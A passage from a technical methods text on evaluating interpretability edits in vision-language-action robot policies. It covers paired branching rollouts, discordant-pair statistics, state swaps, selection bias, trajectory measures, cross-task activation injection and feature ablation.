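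Pakdamansavoji checked the method with 293 continuations in which nothing changed. Of these, 283 matched the original bit for bit, and 290 had the same outcome on every instruction. All ten mismatches came from an extra collision check that the code ran whenever it applied a change, even an empty one. Without the check, all ten matched. Unedited continuations should therefore run through the same code as edited ones. For an activation edit, that means intercepting the activation and writing back its original value.

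The success test may depend on stored information as well as the current scene. In CALVIN, the test for whether the robot has pushed a block compares the scene with a reference recorded when the instruction began. If a rollout branches halfway through the push without also restoring that reference, the test will count only the second half.

### What shared random numbers buy

Let A be the outcome with the edit and B the outcome without it. The variance of their difference is

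Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

so anything that makes A and B rise and fall together makes the effect easier to measure. Two continuations of π0.5 that draw different noise, for example, can end differently even when the edit does nothing. With the same noise, an edit that does nothing gives a difference of exactly zero.

For success rates, matching helps by reducing the number of *discordant pairs*, in which only one continuation succeeds. Suppose a policy succeeds 70% of the time and an edit has no effect on it. Independent continuations with and without the edit would disagree in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, of pairs, while perfectly matched continuations would never disagree.

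Two continuations that start with the same seed can still receive different noise. If the edited robot knocks something over and this makes the simulator draw one extra random number, every later draw from that stream shifts by one place. It is safer to compute a new seed for each decision from the branch point and the decision's index, so that the tenth chunk gets the same noise in both continuations whatever happened before. Pakdamansavoji also seeds each policy query separately.

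Pairing helps less once the trajectories diverge, because the same random number no longer has the same effect in both. Noise that sends the gripper around the left side of the bowl in one continuation may send it into the rim in the other. As the observations become less alike, the covariance usually falls towards zero, and a pair gives little more precision than two independent rollouts. This happens sooner in loops that diverge faster. The estimated average difference between edited and unedited continuations remains unbiased, because sharing random numbers affects only its precision.

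Late in a chaotic rollout, a single pair of edited and unedited continuations is weak evidence, so a third continuation should run from the same branch point with a control edit in a random direction.

### Swapping states between two policies

Branching can also show whether a policy fails because it chooses badly or because it has already reached a bad state. *Let It Be Simple* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a small VLA policy with a version that received no *arm state*, the sensor readings of the arm's position. On recorded demonstrations, the no-state policy's error was 0.93 to 1.03 times that of the full policy, so there was essentially no difference in an open-loop test. In closed loop, over 500 LIBERO-Object episodes each, the full policy succeeded in 99.6% and the no-state policy in 18.2%.

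Chen and colleagues attribute the open-loop result to LIBERO's fixed scenes, where a policy can largely work out the arm's position from the camera images. To investigate the closed-loop failures, they took snapshots at matching steps from successful rollouts of the full policy and failed rollouts of the no-state policy, then let both policies continue from both sets. Each cell of the table covers 36 continuations, from 18 snapshots with two noise draws each.

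| Snapshot taken from | Policy that continues | Success from before the grasp | Success from the grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy | Full | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Full policy | No-state | 38.9% | 50.0% |
| No-state policy | Full | 94.4% | 91.7% |
| No-state policy | No-state | 5.6% | 5.6% |

Before the grasp, the gap between the full policy in its own states and the no-state policy in its own states is 94.4 points. There are two ways to divide it:

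- Changing the policy and then the snapshot lowers success from 100.0% to 38.9% and then to 5.6%. The policy accounts for 61.1 points and the state for 33.3.
- Changing the snapshot and then the policy lowers success from 100.0% to 94.4% and then to 5.6%. The state accounts for 5.6 points and the policy for 88.8.

Neither order is more correct. They give different results because the two factors interact. When started from the no-state policy's snapshots, the full policy does 5.6 points worse and the no-state policy does 33.3 points worse. A policy can nearly always recover from those states, but only if it can correct the arm's position. Averaging the two orders would attribute about 75 points to the policy and about 19 to the state, and would hide this interaction.

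The swap controls only where a continuation starts. A no-state policy that begins in a good state soon reaches new states through its own actions, so the 61.1 points include harm from states it reached after the branch. This probably explains why a policy that copies demonstrations so well still fails most of the time when it starts from the full policy's snapshots.

Chen and colleagues do not state whether they retrained the policy without the arm state or only removed the input at test time. The open-loop result suggests retraining, because a network that had learned to rely on the arm state would probably copy demonstrations less accurately without it. Their interpretation, that the arm state makes the task easier to learn, also fits retraining. But they describe every row of their input comparison as using the same policy, and another version of the paper gives the no-state success rate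 on LIBERO-Object as 0.0%. If they retrained, the swap compares two networks that learned different strategies; if they did not, part of the failure may come from spoofing. An experimenter who applies the design to an internal component can avoid this ambiguity by keeping the weights fixed and switching only the ablation on or off.

The choice of snapshots also exaggerates the contrast between the two policies. All the full policy's snapshots came from successes and all the no-state policy's came from failures, so the gap is 94.4 points, compared with 81.4 in ordinary episodes. The estimates are also imprecise because the cells are small. If the 36 continuations behind the 38.9% success rate were independent, its 95% confidence interval would be about 25% to 55%. If the two continuations from each snapshot always agreed, there would be only 18 independent results, and the interval would be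 about 20% to 61%. The collapse of the no-state policy is far too large to be chance, but the size of the interaction is quite uncertain.

### Separating the timing of a change from the state it arrives in

An ablation that starts late in a task often does less harm than one that starts early. The component may matter less by then, or the arm may simply have less left to do. *CALVIN-MAX* separates similar explanations for changes to the robot's surroundings. Each test changes something during one instruction, for example by moving a block, shifting the camera or adding noise to the images, and compares three runs that are identical until that instruction begins:

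- *Base* continues without a change.
- *Pre* receives the change as the instruction begins.
- *Mid* receives the same change when the robot is already moving, usually as the gripper nears the object.

The difference between Base and Pre shows how much a change lowers performance when it is present from the start, and the difference between Pre and Mid shows the effect of introducing it later. When the camera shifted, the VLA model X-VLA completed the instruction in 82.8% of Base runs, 49.4% of Pre runs and 63.8% of Mid runs. Shifting the camera from the start therefore lowered the success rate by 33.4 percentage points, and shifting it mid-run lowered it by 14.4 points less.

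Across ten policies, changes to what the robot sees reduced performance by 5.4 points less when they were introduced mid-motion. For changes to the scene's layout or to the robot itself, timing had no detectable effect (−0.6 points, interval −2.2 to +0.9). A half-finished reach is still useful when the images become noisy, but it may be useless if the bowl the robot was reaching for has moved.

To find out where the benefit came from, Pakdamansavoji added a *rewound* run. It follows Mid up to the change, then returns the arm and the policy's memory to their states at the start of the instruction, but leaves the world changed. If Mid does better only because of the progress made before the change, the rewound run should lose that advantage and match Pre. It did lose the advantage, scoring 3.0 to 20.4 points below Mid for all ten policies. But it came within 3 points of Pre, the margin fixed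 in advance, for only three policies, and for most of the others it did worse than Pre.

Most of this shortfall came from the time limit. The rewound run had only the steps that Mid had left, typically 28 to 66 fewer than Pre's 360. When Pre had the same number of steps as the rewound run, the largest gap shrank from 12.4 points to 1.3, and nine of the ten policies came within 1.8 points. Pakdamansavoji added this comparison after settling on the main tests, so it is weaker evidence, but it shows that a time limit can look like an effect of state. Branches from different moments therefore need the same number of remaining steps to be comparable.

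Another run discarded only the queued actions, which the policy had planned from the clean images. For X-VLA, which executes 20 actions before it processes another image, the queue accounted for 4.7 of the 6.2 points by which Mid beat the rewound run. The four policies that plan again at every step also did better in Mid than after rewinding, so the benefit doesn't require a queue. Their advantage could come from the arm's position or from memory. The rewound run resets both, but resetting one at a time could separate their effects.

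These results are a reason for caution when comparing activation edits that start at different times and all last until the end of the rollout. When an edit starts later, the intact policy makes more of the decisions, so the edit will usually look less harmful even if the component matters equally throughout. Applying each edit for the same number of decisions avoids this problem.

### How many pairs an experiment needs

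Let n be the number of pairs, b the number in which only the unedited continuation succeeds, and c the number in which only the edited one does. Then

effect = (c − b)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Pairs in which both continuations succeed or both fail contribute nothing to the difference.

The π0.5 results in *CALVIN-MAX* illustrate the calculation if Base is treated as the unedited run and Mid as the edited one. Of the 1,377 cases, both runs succeeded in 944, only Base in 89, only Mid in 20, and neither in 324. The effect is (20 − 89)/1,377 = −69/1,377, or −5.0 percentage points. The standard error is √(109 − 69²/1,377)/1,377, or 0.75 points, so the 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) is −6.5 to −3.5 points.

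If the success rates of 75.0% and 70.0% had come from unrelated rollouts, the interval for the difference would run from −8.3 to −1.7 percentage points. It would take about five times as many unrelated rollouts to match the precision of the paired ones. Pairing is more precise here because the outcomes differed in only 8% of pairs, compared with the 40% expected from independent rollouts with the same success rates.

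Two details make this example look better than a typical experiment. In 30% of the cases the change never took place, for instance because the robot had already failed an earlier instruction. Pakdamansavoji kept those cases and gave Mid the outcome of Base, so the two agree automatically. This avoids choosing cases by what happened in the rollout, but it dilutes the effect. Several cases can also share one Base rollout, so they are not fully independent. *CALVIN-MAX* accounts for this in its intervals by resampling whole chains of instructions instead of single cases. Branch points from the same rollout also need to be resampled together.

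To plan an experiment, let q be the expected share of discordant pairs, d the expected effect and w the acceptable margin on either side, all as fractions. The number of pairs needed is roughly

n ≈ 3.84 (q − d²)/w²

With an effect of 5 points and a margin of 5 points, the comparison requires about 120 pairs if 8% are discordant, 300 if 20% are, and 610 if 40% are. A pilot of 50 pairs gives a rough estimate of q, the fraction of pairs that are discordant.

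With few discordant pairs, an exact test is more reliable than this formula. If the edit has no effect on success, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way. The chance that they all go the same way is 6% for five pairs and 3% for six. So an experiment with fewer than six discordant pairs can't reach the usual 5% threshold, however many other pairs it contains.

Extra pairs of rollouts from the same state add less information than pairs from new states. If the results of m pairs from one state have correlation ρ, they provide as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent pairs. With ρ = 0.5, ten pairs from one state provide as much information as about 1.8 independent pairs.

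### Selecting rollouts by their outcome

Testing an edit only on failed rollouts can overstate its effect, because some failed rollouts succeed on a second attempt without any edit. Suppose half of all starting states are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Among failures, 87.5% come from hard states and 12.5% from easy ones, so an unedited rerun with new random numbers succeeds 0.875 × 0.3 + 0.125 × 0.9, or 37.5%, of the time. An experimenter who compared this with the original 0% would credit a useless edit with rescuing more than a third of the failures. Testing only on successful rollouts can make a useless edit look harmful, because some of them fail when repeated.

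*Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) contains results that need this check. Its policy looks up a similar recorded demonstration at every step and uses it to guide the next actions. In one simulated task, the policy pushes a T-shaped block to a target position at a given angle. It succeeded in 34.9% of episodes at seven angles absent from training. Park and colleagues selected five successes and five failures at each of these angles, then reran those episodes while *masking* attention to the demonstration at layer 10, which stopped the action-producing part of the network from reading the demonstration at that layer.

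When the episodes were rerun with the mask, the number of successes fell from 35 of 35 to 21 in the group selected for having succeeded and rose from 0 of 35 to 8 in the group selected for having failed. Park and colleagues conclude that the policy needs to read the demonstration at this layer and that reading it too strongly causes failures. They report no unmasked reruns. If outcomes depended only on fresh random noise, about 12 of the 35 episodes in either group would succeed when rerun without the mask. If outcomes also depended partly on the starting state, more than 12 of the original successes and fewer than 12 of the original failures would succeed. The masked results fit this pattern, so they could have occurred even if the mask had no effect.

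A rough calculation corrects for how the episodes were selected. For each angle, it weights the masked success rate in each group by that group's share of ordinary episodes, then adds the two results. Averaged over the seven angles, the expected success rate with masking is 36.9%, compared with 34.9% without it. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, and the calculation assumes that the selected episodes were typical successes and failures. On this evidence, masking layer 10 has no clear effect on overall success.

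Park and colleagues also masked layer 15, and 20 of the 35 selected successes still succeeded. They report no such test on the failures, so the same calculation isn't possible for that layer. They describe the layer-10 rescues as largest at 0° and ±60°, the angles where failed episodes showed the strongest attention to the demonstration. But their results list one rescue in five at 0°, the same as at three other angles, and two in five at ±60°. With five episodes per angle, a difference of one rescue means very little.

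If the reruns reused the original random numbers and would have reproduced the original outcomes without the mask, then the mask caused the 14 changes from success to failure and the 8 from failure to success. That still would not show that reading the demonstration matters in general, because an irrelevant mask of similar size might change as many outcomes in each direction.

The remedy is to use the original outcome only to select episodes, then rerun each selected episode several times with new seeds, both with and without the edit, and compare the reruns with each other. Chen and colleagues' snapshot swap includes this control. From snapshots taken before the grasp in failed episodes, the no-state policy succeeded in 2 of 36 continuations and the full policy in 34, so luck on a second attempt explains very little of the rescue.

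Selection can also occur after the edit. In *CALVIN-MAX*, a change made the next instruction 5.0 to 16.8 points less likely to succeed, depending on the policy. This comparison includes only cases in which the robot completed the affected instruction both with and without the change, so the result applies only to those cases. If the paper had instead compared all runs that completed the affected instruction with the change to all runs that completed it without the change, the first group would have contained fewer difficult cases, and the change would probably have looked less harmful.

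Choosing the most striking result from a search has a similar effect. In the 672 cases Pakdamansavoji used to form hypotheses, the timing effect differed between the two kinds of change by an average of 9.3 points. In new cases, the difference was 6.0 points. Someone who searches many features, windows or strengths for the largest effect should likewise measure that effect again on new branch points.

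### Robots that cannot be reset exactly

In experiments on a physical robot, nobody can restore every object's exact position and velocity. The policy's memory, queued actions and random seeds can still be restored exactly, because they are data. Computing the edited commands without executing them, as Häon and colleagues did, gives only the fixed-state effect.

The experimenter can measure the outcome by choosing a set of object placements and running both conditions from each. Lining up the live camera image with a saved one helps restore a placement. The order of the two conditions should be random for each placement, so that changes in lighting, battery charge or wear don't favour either one. The person who resets the scene and judges success should not know which condition is running. Running the unedited policy twice from some placements shows how much the matching helps. If the outcomes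 of two trials from the same placement differ as often as those from different placements, matched pairs are no better than separate rollouts.

Another design doesn't require returning the robot to an earlier state. Each trial starts normally, and when a chosen event occurs, such as the gripper coming near the bowl, a computer randomly assigns the trial to receive the edit or not. The edited and unedited trials therefore have the same kinds of history on average. The experimenter can also record the scene at that moment to adjust for chance differences, such as how far the gripper was off centre.

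These designs need more trials than exact branching, and robot studies often have few. Park and colleagues gave their retrieval-based policy human-hand demonstrations of two new tasks and ran ten trials per task on a real robot. The policy placed a bottle in a box 8 times, compared with once for a policy without retrieval, and closed a cabinet 3 times, compared with none. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would occur about 0.5% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 3 to 0 about 21% of the time. Even with 100 unpaired trials per condition, the estimated difference has a margin of error of about 13 points when success rates are near 65%.

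## Measuring how behaviour changed as well as whether the task succeeded

Success rates count all successful rollouts as identical, even if the edited policy fumbled the grasp, tried again and took twice as long. They also count all failures as identical, even if in one the arm reached for the wrong object. To find out what a component does, an experimenter also needs to record how the arm moved and which objects it touched.

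### What success rate and return miss

*RoboEval* (2025) points out that two policies can have the same success rate while one moves fluently and the other erratically. Return doesn't capture this difference either when the only reward is for finishing. A reward that shrinks with time would reveal a delay but not its cause.

Editing activations can change how a policy behaves even when it still completes the task. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin and colleagues multiplied one feature per task in π0.5's action expert by 1.5 in two bowl-placing tasks. The arm lifted the bowl 6.1 cm higher in the first task and 7.2 cm higher in the second, and it succeeded in every trial (30 and 20, respectively). These two features stood out among twelve they screened, so the true effects may be smaller. In a later test of a different feature on 30 new starting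 states, the same scaling increased the lift height by only 0.9 cm (95% interval 0.4 to 1.5), and the arm succeeded 29 times.

Jin and colleagues also set single features of OpenVLA to zero and measured how far the hand strayed from its path in the unedited rollout. When both the edited and unedited rollouts succeeded, the average deviation was 4.47 cm for features their ranking selected and 1.84 cm for random features. The comparison is approximate because the successful pairs in the two groups may not have the same starting states.

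A policy can also succeed without using the instruction. *DERAIL* (2026) changed one input at a time for five policies on LIBERO and kept the original success tests. It replaced the instruction with "remain still", every camera image with a uniform colour, or the arm's sensor readings with their values at the start of the rollout. Two of the policies, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, are *world-action models*, which build on learned predictions of how a scene will change. Each average in the table for a changed input covers 2,000 rollouts. The success rates with unchanged inputs come from the policies' own papers or releases.

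| Policy | Normal | "Remain still", all suites | "Remain still", LIBERO-Object | "Remain still", LIBERO-Goal | Uniform images | Frozen arm readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 60.3% | 96.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% | 41.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 19.3% | 30.2% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 7.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 55.6% | 66.6% | 12.8% | 1.9% | not used |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 46.0% | 86.6% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 86.6% |
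| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 58.7% | 58.0% | 9.8% | 0.1% | not used |

A policy that obeyed "remain still" would score zero everywhere. The scores are much lower on LIBERO-Goal because its ten tasks share one scene, so a policy can't tell from the images which task the experimenter wants. In the other suites, it often can, so OpenVLA-OFT's normal success on LIBERO-Object is almost no evidence that it uses the instruction there. The collapse without images is harder to interpret because a uniform image is unlike anything in training, while "remain still" is an ordinary sentence. The two columns therefore don't fairly compare how much the policies rely on vision and language.

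Without images, π0.5 succeeded in 37 of 500 LIBERO-Goal rollouts (7.4%), but some of these successes were accidents. Its arm kept drifting towards the stove while rotating and sometimes struck the knob, which counts as success on "turn on the stove". If all 37 successes came from that task, which has 50 rollouts, the policy's success rate on it was 74%.

Counting failures can also obscure what the robot did. *DERAIL* also changed the instruction partway through a task. When the change came late, π0 almost never completed the new task, but in 31.3% of 240 rollouts it completed a different one. *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve policies on scenes where the robot had to select the right object. In 84.6% of the failures, the robot moved an object it had not been told to move. A low success rate alone would have wrongly suggested that the policies could not handle objects,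 when most of them evidently could.

### How other measures mislead

Most alternatives compare an edited rollout with an unedited one, and they can mislead when their timing differs. Suppose an edit makes the arm pause for ten steps and then carry the bowl along its usual straight path at 1 cm per step. While both arms are carrying the bowl, their hands are 10 cm apart at each step, even though they follow the same path. Comparing their actions shows no difference during this period, because the commands are identical. But when the unedited arm starts lowering the bowl, the edited arm is still moving sideways, so the same comparison then shows a difference.

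*Dynamic time warping* (DTW) removes this problem by matching the points of two paths in order and allowing one point on either path to match several on the other. The paused arm's path then has a distance of zero from the normal one. Because this distance doesn't reflect the pause, experimenters who use DTW should also report completion times.

| Measure | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
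| Similarity of actions at matching steps | Whether the commands changed | Compares different phases of the task after a delay |
| Distance between hands at matching steps | How far the edit moved the arm | Counts a delay as a change of route |
| DTW distance | Whether the route changed | Hides pauses and changes of speed |
| Time to completion | Hesitation and repeated attempts | Has no value for failed rollouts |
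| Path length | Detours and unnecessary movement | Grows with the length of the rollout |
| First object touched or moved | Which object the robot chose | Depends on a threshold, and the event may never happen |

Average completion time can be misleading because it excludes failed rollouts. Suppose half of all starting states are easy and take 80 steps, and half are hard and take 160. An edit that slows the easy cases to 90 steps and makes every hard case fail lowers the mean time of successful rollouts from 120 to 90, which looks like an improvement. Plotting the share of all rollouts that have completed the task by each step avoids this mistake.

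*Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) defines path length as the total distance the hand travels. This measure is more useful alongside displacement, the distance between the hand's start and end points. *DERAIL* used both to test whether OpenVLA-OFT, after training on examples of "remain still", could stop when given that instruction. In the 100 steps after the instruction changed to "remain still", the hand travelled 41.3 cm on average and finished 23.2 cm from where it had been. Trembling on the spot would give a long path but almost no displacement, so the policy had clearly continued to move the hand to a new position.

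Event-level measures depend less on timing, but their results depend on the thresholds chosen. Li and colleagues record the first contact with a force of at least 0.1 newtons, which includes accidental touches. They also record the first candidate object that moves at least 5 cm, which excludes light touches but can't be used for tasks that don't require moving an object that far. They count rollouts without a qualifying event as incorrect, but record them separately from wrong choices.

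A policy may even choose the correct object by luck. *ManipScope* therefore runs each starting state several times, naming a different object in the instruction each time. Ten policies chose correctly under every instruction in only 3.9% of 1,000 states. A policy that ignored the instruction and chose at random would do so in 16% of states, and one that always preferred the same object would never do so. An agent built on the language model GPT-6 reached 88%, so the requests were feasible.

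The same paper reports that copying internal representations from a run with one instruction into a run with another can change the predicted action without shifting it towards the first run's goal. The experimenter therefore has to measure the direction of the change as well as its size.

### Writing one task's activations into another

Grant and colleagues built a directional measure for their cross-task injections, in which activations recorded during task A overwrite those of the same policy during task B. Let aₜ be the action at step t of the injected rollout, and let aₜᴬ and aₜᴮ be the actions in ordinary rollouts of the two tasks. The cosine of two action vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Then

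Δₜ = cos(aₜ, aₜᴬ) − cos(aₜ, aₜᴮ)

is positive when the action is more like A's. The *override rate* is

P(Δₜ > τ, given that |Δₜ| > τ), with τ = 0.05

The condition excludes a *tie band*, where the action is about equally similar to both. The formula describes single steps, but the results and their confidence intervals are calculated over whole rollouts. The table also shows the rate with ties included. For X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, a 3-billion-parameter VLA model, that rate is based on the direction the hand moved.

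| Model | Rollouts | Success at task B | Override rate, ties excluded | Override rate, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 52.8% (hand velocity) |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% (hand velocity) |

The tie band contains only 0.3% of π0.5's steps, so excluding it hardly affects the result. For X-VLA it contains 60.0% of steps, so the 99.8% rate describes a minority of the data. Including the ties lowers X-VLA's rate to 39.5%, measured by action similarity.

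Rates near 50% are ambiguous. As a control, Grant and colleagues replaced the recorded activations in π0.5 with random directions of the same length. The resulting actions had an average cosine of about zero with both tasks, but the override rate was 50% without a tie band. This is because meaningless motion is equally likely to be closer to either task. The rates for SmolVLA and GR00T could mean that about half of the rollouts followed A or that many followed neither task. Reporting the similarity to A would help distinguish these cases. For SmolVLA, the average combines a rate of 78.6% for injection into the action expert with 25.6% for injection into the vision-language part.

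GR00T's two rates also differ by far more than the difference in samples can explain. By action similarity, 154 of 270 rollouts followed A. The velocity measure covers only 180 of these. Even if all 90 missing rollouts followed A by action similarity, so did 64 of the other 180, or 36%. By velocity, only 6.7% of the 180 did. This may be because an action vector also includes rotation and the gripper command. Two commands that move the hand in opposite directions at 0.3 of full speed, both with the gripper value at −1, have a cosine similarity of 0.83. A rollout could therefore count as following A because its gripper commands matched, even if the hand moved in a different direction.

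Measured by the DTW distance between paths, 87.0% of 338 π0.5 rollouts were closer to A, compared with 98.5% by cosine similarity of actions. On LIBERO-Long the figures were 45.8% and 95.8%, from only 24 rollouts. Grant and colleagues attribute that gap to differences in rollout length and see no reason to doubt the cosine result. But an arm can repeat the general direction of A's commands and still end up somewhere else, because errors in position accumulate. Shuffling the recorded steps lowered the override rate only from 100% to 87.0%, so a rollout can count as following A even when A's movements are in the wrong order.

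### The test on a physical arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. They fine-tuned the policy on seven tabletop tasks, in which it succeeded 76.2% of the time. They then swapped activations between two of the tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. The table gives the number of trials in which the arm performed the recorded task instead of the instructed one.

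| Recorded task | Instructed task | Recorded activations | No injection | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack the blocks | Toy in the bowl | 26/26 | 0/24 | 0/25 |
| Toy in the bowl | Stack the blocks | 18/26 | 0/25 | 1/23 |

In the eight trials where the arm did not perform the recorded toy task, it still reached for the toy first and deviated from the task only after failing to grasp the toy. The controls show that a large disturbance alone does not make the arm switch tasks.

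The experimenters then moved the object used in the recorded task by 10 to 15 cm and injected the activations again. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded place and closed its gripper there. If another block occupied that place, the arm picked it up, and when two blocks had swapped places, it stacked them in the wrong order. The experimenters concluded from these trials and the simulations that the policy uses *coordinate-bound motor programs*, computations that reproduce a path anchored to fixed positions in the workspace.

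### Why the replay does not show what the policy represents

The arm's behaviour after injection follows from how π0.5 produces actions, whatever its activations represent. π0.5 starts a chunk from random noise ε and refines it in ten steps, each of which adds a correction computed from the action expert's last layer. During the recording, the chunk was therefore

aᴬ = εᴬ + (the sum of A's corrections)

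The injection replaces that layer's whole output, so the current image and instruction can no longer influence the corrections. The new chunk is

a = εᴮ + (the sum of A's corrections) = aᴬ + (εᴮ − εᴬ)

Grant and colleagues gave this formula and confirmed that the commands exactly match A's when the noise is the same. They reused the noise on the physical arm, so the arm received A's recorded commands. In simulation they drew new noise. In two test draws, this caused errors two to four times the size of the action. The override rate could stay high because the extra noise favours neither task.

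The displaced-object test can't distinguish a policy that stores coordinates from one that tracks objects. Even if a policy found every object perfectly from its images, its last layer during the recording would have produced the commands for reaching the object's original position. Injecting those activations after someone moved the object would send the arm to that position, as in the 50 trials. The random-direction control can't distinguish the two policies either, because replaying recorded motor commands would also beat random noise.

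Some evidence even points the other way. Without injection, the same fine-tuned policy reached the displaced object when given the matching instruction, so it was evidently using the current image to aim.

The arm couldn't have reacted to a missed grasp of the toy while its commands came entirely from a recording, so those eight trials may have diverged after the recording ended, when the arm tended to cycle through fragments of its trained tasks. Knowing when each trial diverged would settle this.

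The argument also changes how to read other results. Fine-tuning π0.5 on a tenth of the data left the override rate at 54 of 54, which a replay would produce regardless of the training. The lower rate for SmolVLA may be partly due to a weaker edit. The experimenters replaced only what one part of each layer adds to the activations, so the current scene could still affect the action. The paper attributes the difference to how SmolVLA connects its vision-language part to its action expert. Only the paper's explanation predicts that the gap would remain after equally complete edits.

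### What the other evidence adds

Edits to the vision-language part are more informative because the action expert can still respond to the current image. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and added a single direction to the activations in an early layer of this part. π0.5 then completed the chosen LIBERO-Goal task in 113 of 150 rollouts, compared with 139 with the true instruction, 12 with the filler alone, 6 with a random direction and 2 with another task's direction. So the direction carries information about which task to perform, and the rest of the policy uses it. However, the researchers computed the direction in the same scene where they tested it, so it could specify either an object or the place where that object always stands.

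Benchmarks with displaced objects test the intact policy. When Zhou and colleagues (2025) moved the objects, π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. Coordinate-bound programs would explain this drop, but so would a policy that heads for the right object and then misses the grasp because the view is unfamiliar. Recording the hand's position when the gripper first closes could distinguish these explanations, which the success rate alone can't do.

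*DERAIL* offers another hint that position matters. In 20 arrangements of the scene, the instruction changed to "remain still" when OpenVLA-OFT was already partway towards a bowl, and the policy lifted the bowl every time. In other runs with the same instruction, the hand started 5 cm above its usual initial position, and the policy never lifted the bowl. The hand finished closest to the demonstrations for turning on the stove. The two sets of runs began at different stages of the task, so they don't isolate the effect of the extra 5 cm. They suggest that the policy's behaviour depends on where the arm is relative to the scene, but not that the policy remembers where the bowl should be.

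### An experiment that would decide

The simplest test needs no injection. Move the target object from p to q, run the intact policy, and record the position g at which the gripper first closes. The share of the displacement that the hand follows is

s = (g − p)·(q − p) / |q − p|²

A value of 0 means the hand went to the object's old position, and a value of 1 means it followed the object. Trials in which the gripper never closes need a separate count. Moving everything on the table together while the robot stays in place then tests whether the policy uses absolute coordinates or positions relative to the rest of the scene. Grant and colleagues mention the possibility that it uses relative positions but did not test it.

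| What guides the reach | Only the object moves | The whole scene moves |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute coordinates | Old place (s = 0) | Old place (s = 0) |
| Position relative to the scene | Old place (s = 0) | New place (s = 1) |
| The object itself | New place (s = 1) | New place (s = 1) |

To find out what a set of activations represents, the experimenter could repeat both tests with an edit that still lets the current image affect the action. The single direction in π0.5's vision-language part is a good candidate for this edit. The experimenter would compute it with the object at p, apply it with the object at q, and check where the hand goes. Replaying the recorded commands gives the comparison for s = 0.

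A fixed-state test can check beforehand whether such a route exists. The test keeps the edit active and the memory and random noise unchanged, but replaces the current image with one in which the object is somewhere else. If the action stays exactly the same, the rollout will only replay the recording, and the arm's path cannot show how the policy represents its target.

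## Explaining an ablation that changes nothing or breaks everything

Ablating one SAE feature in a robot policy often leaves the success rate unchanged and sometimes reduces it to zero, but neither result is enough to work out what the feature does. Grant and colleagues ablated features linked to concepts, such as an object or a movement, in 15,096 concept-task pairs across five VLA models. The share of pairs with no effect ranged from 28% in SmolVLA to 92% in OpenVLA-OFT. At most layers of π0.5's action expert, at least 40% of the ablations lowered success by 50 percentage points or more.

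### Possible reasons for a null result

Grant and colleagues attribute their null results to redundancy, with several features carrying the same concept, but there are at least seven other possible explanations. Measuring the fixed-state effect on inputs from every phase of the task narrows them down.

| Fixed-state effect on the action | Explanation | Next test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
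| None | The edit never reaches the action | Compare later activations with and without the edit | They are identical to the last bit |
| None | Later layers compensate | Hold those layers at their intact outputs during the ablation | The action now changes |
| None | Another component does the same job | Ablate both | The joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects |
| None | Memory supplies the information | Ablate from the first step, or reset the memory | The action changes once the memory lacks the information |
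| None | The policy does not use the component | All of the tests above | The action still does not change |
| Present | The policy corrects the error through the environment | Push the robot or move an object during the rollout | The ablated policy recovers more slowly or fails |
| Present | The task is too easy to show the damage | Use a harder task or a stricter success test | Success falls |
| Either | There were too few rollouts | Run more matched pairs | The interval excludes any harm large enough to matter |

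The first row catches mistakes in the code. SmolVLA's inference code bypasses the function that normally runs a whole layer, so an edit attached to it does nothing. π0.5 discards the final output of its vision-language part, so an edit there can't affect the action either. When Grant and colleagues tried to transfer activations between tasks in ACT, a small policy without language input, the actions matched the unedited ones exactly. They took this to mean that the edit had no effect at that point in the network, and drew no conclusion about what ACT represents.

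A feature can predict a concept well even if the policy's success doesn't depend on that feature. On LIBERO-Object, ablating π0.5 features chosen for their link to a concept left success at 93%, while ablating features chosen because they tracked the motor commands lowered success by 14 points.

Joint ablation can reveal damage that single ablations miss. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin and colleagues set single random features to zero in the first layer of π0.5's vision-language part, which lowered success by 0.7 points on average. Removing 16 random active features together lowered it by 45.5 points, four times the sum of 16 average single effects. Duplication among features would explain this, but so would the size of the edit, because success can drop suddenly once a disturbance passes a threshold. Making an equally large edit in random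 directions would help distinguish these explanations. At layer 16, removing 16 features had no clear effect. The action expert reads from the vision-language part layer by layer, so an edit there can reach it only through layer 17.

Resetting memory needs its own control, because the reset alone can ruin a rollout, as it did in the button-holding task that Liang and colleagues used. The experimenter should therefore run four conditions: no change, ablation only, reset only, and both. If the policy fails only under both changes, either the memory or the component alone was enough for it to succeed.

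A high success rate can hide damage when the task leaves room for error. In GR00T N1.5, ablating features throughout the rollout lowered success from 100% to 93.9% on LIBERO-Object and to 53.8% on LIBERO-Long. The long tasks are harder and also involve more ablated steps, so the comparison does not show which difference explains the larger drop.

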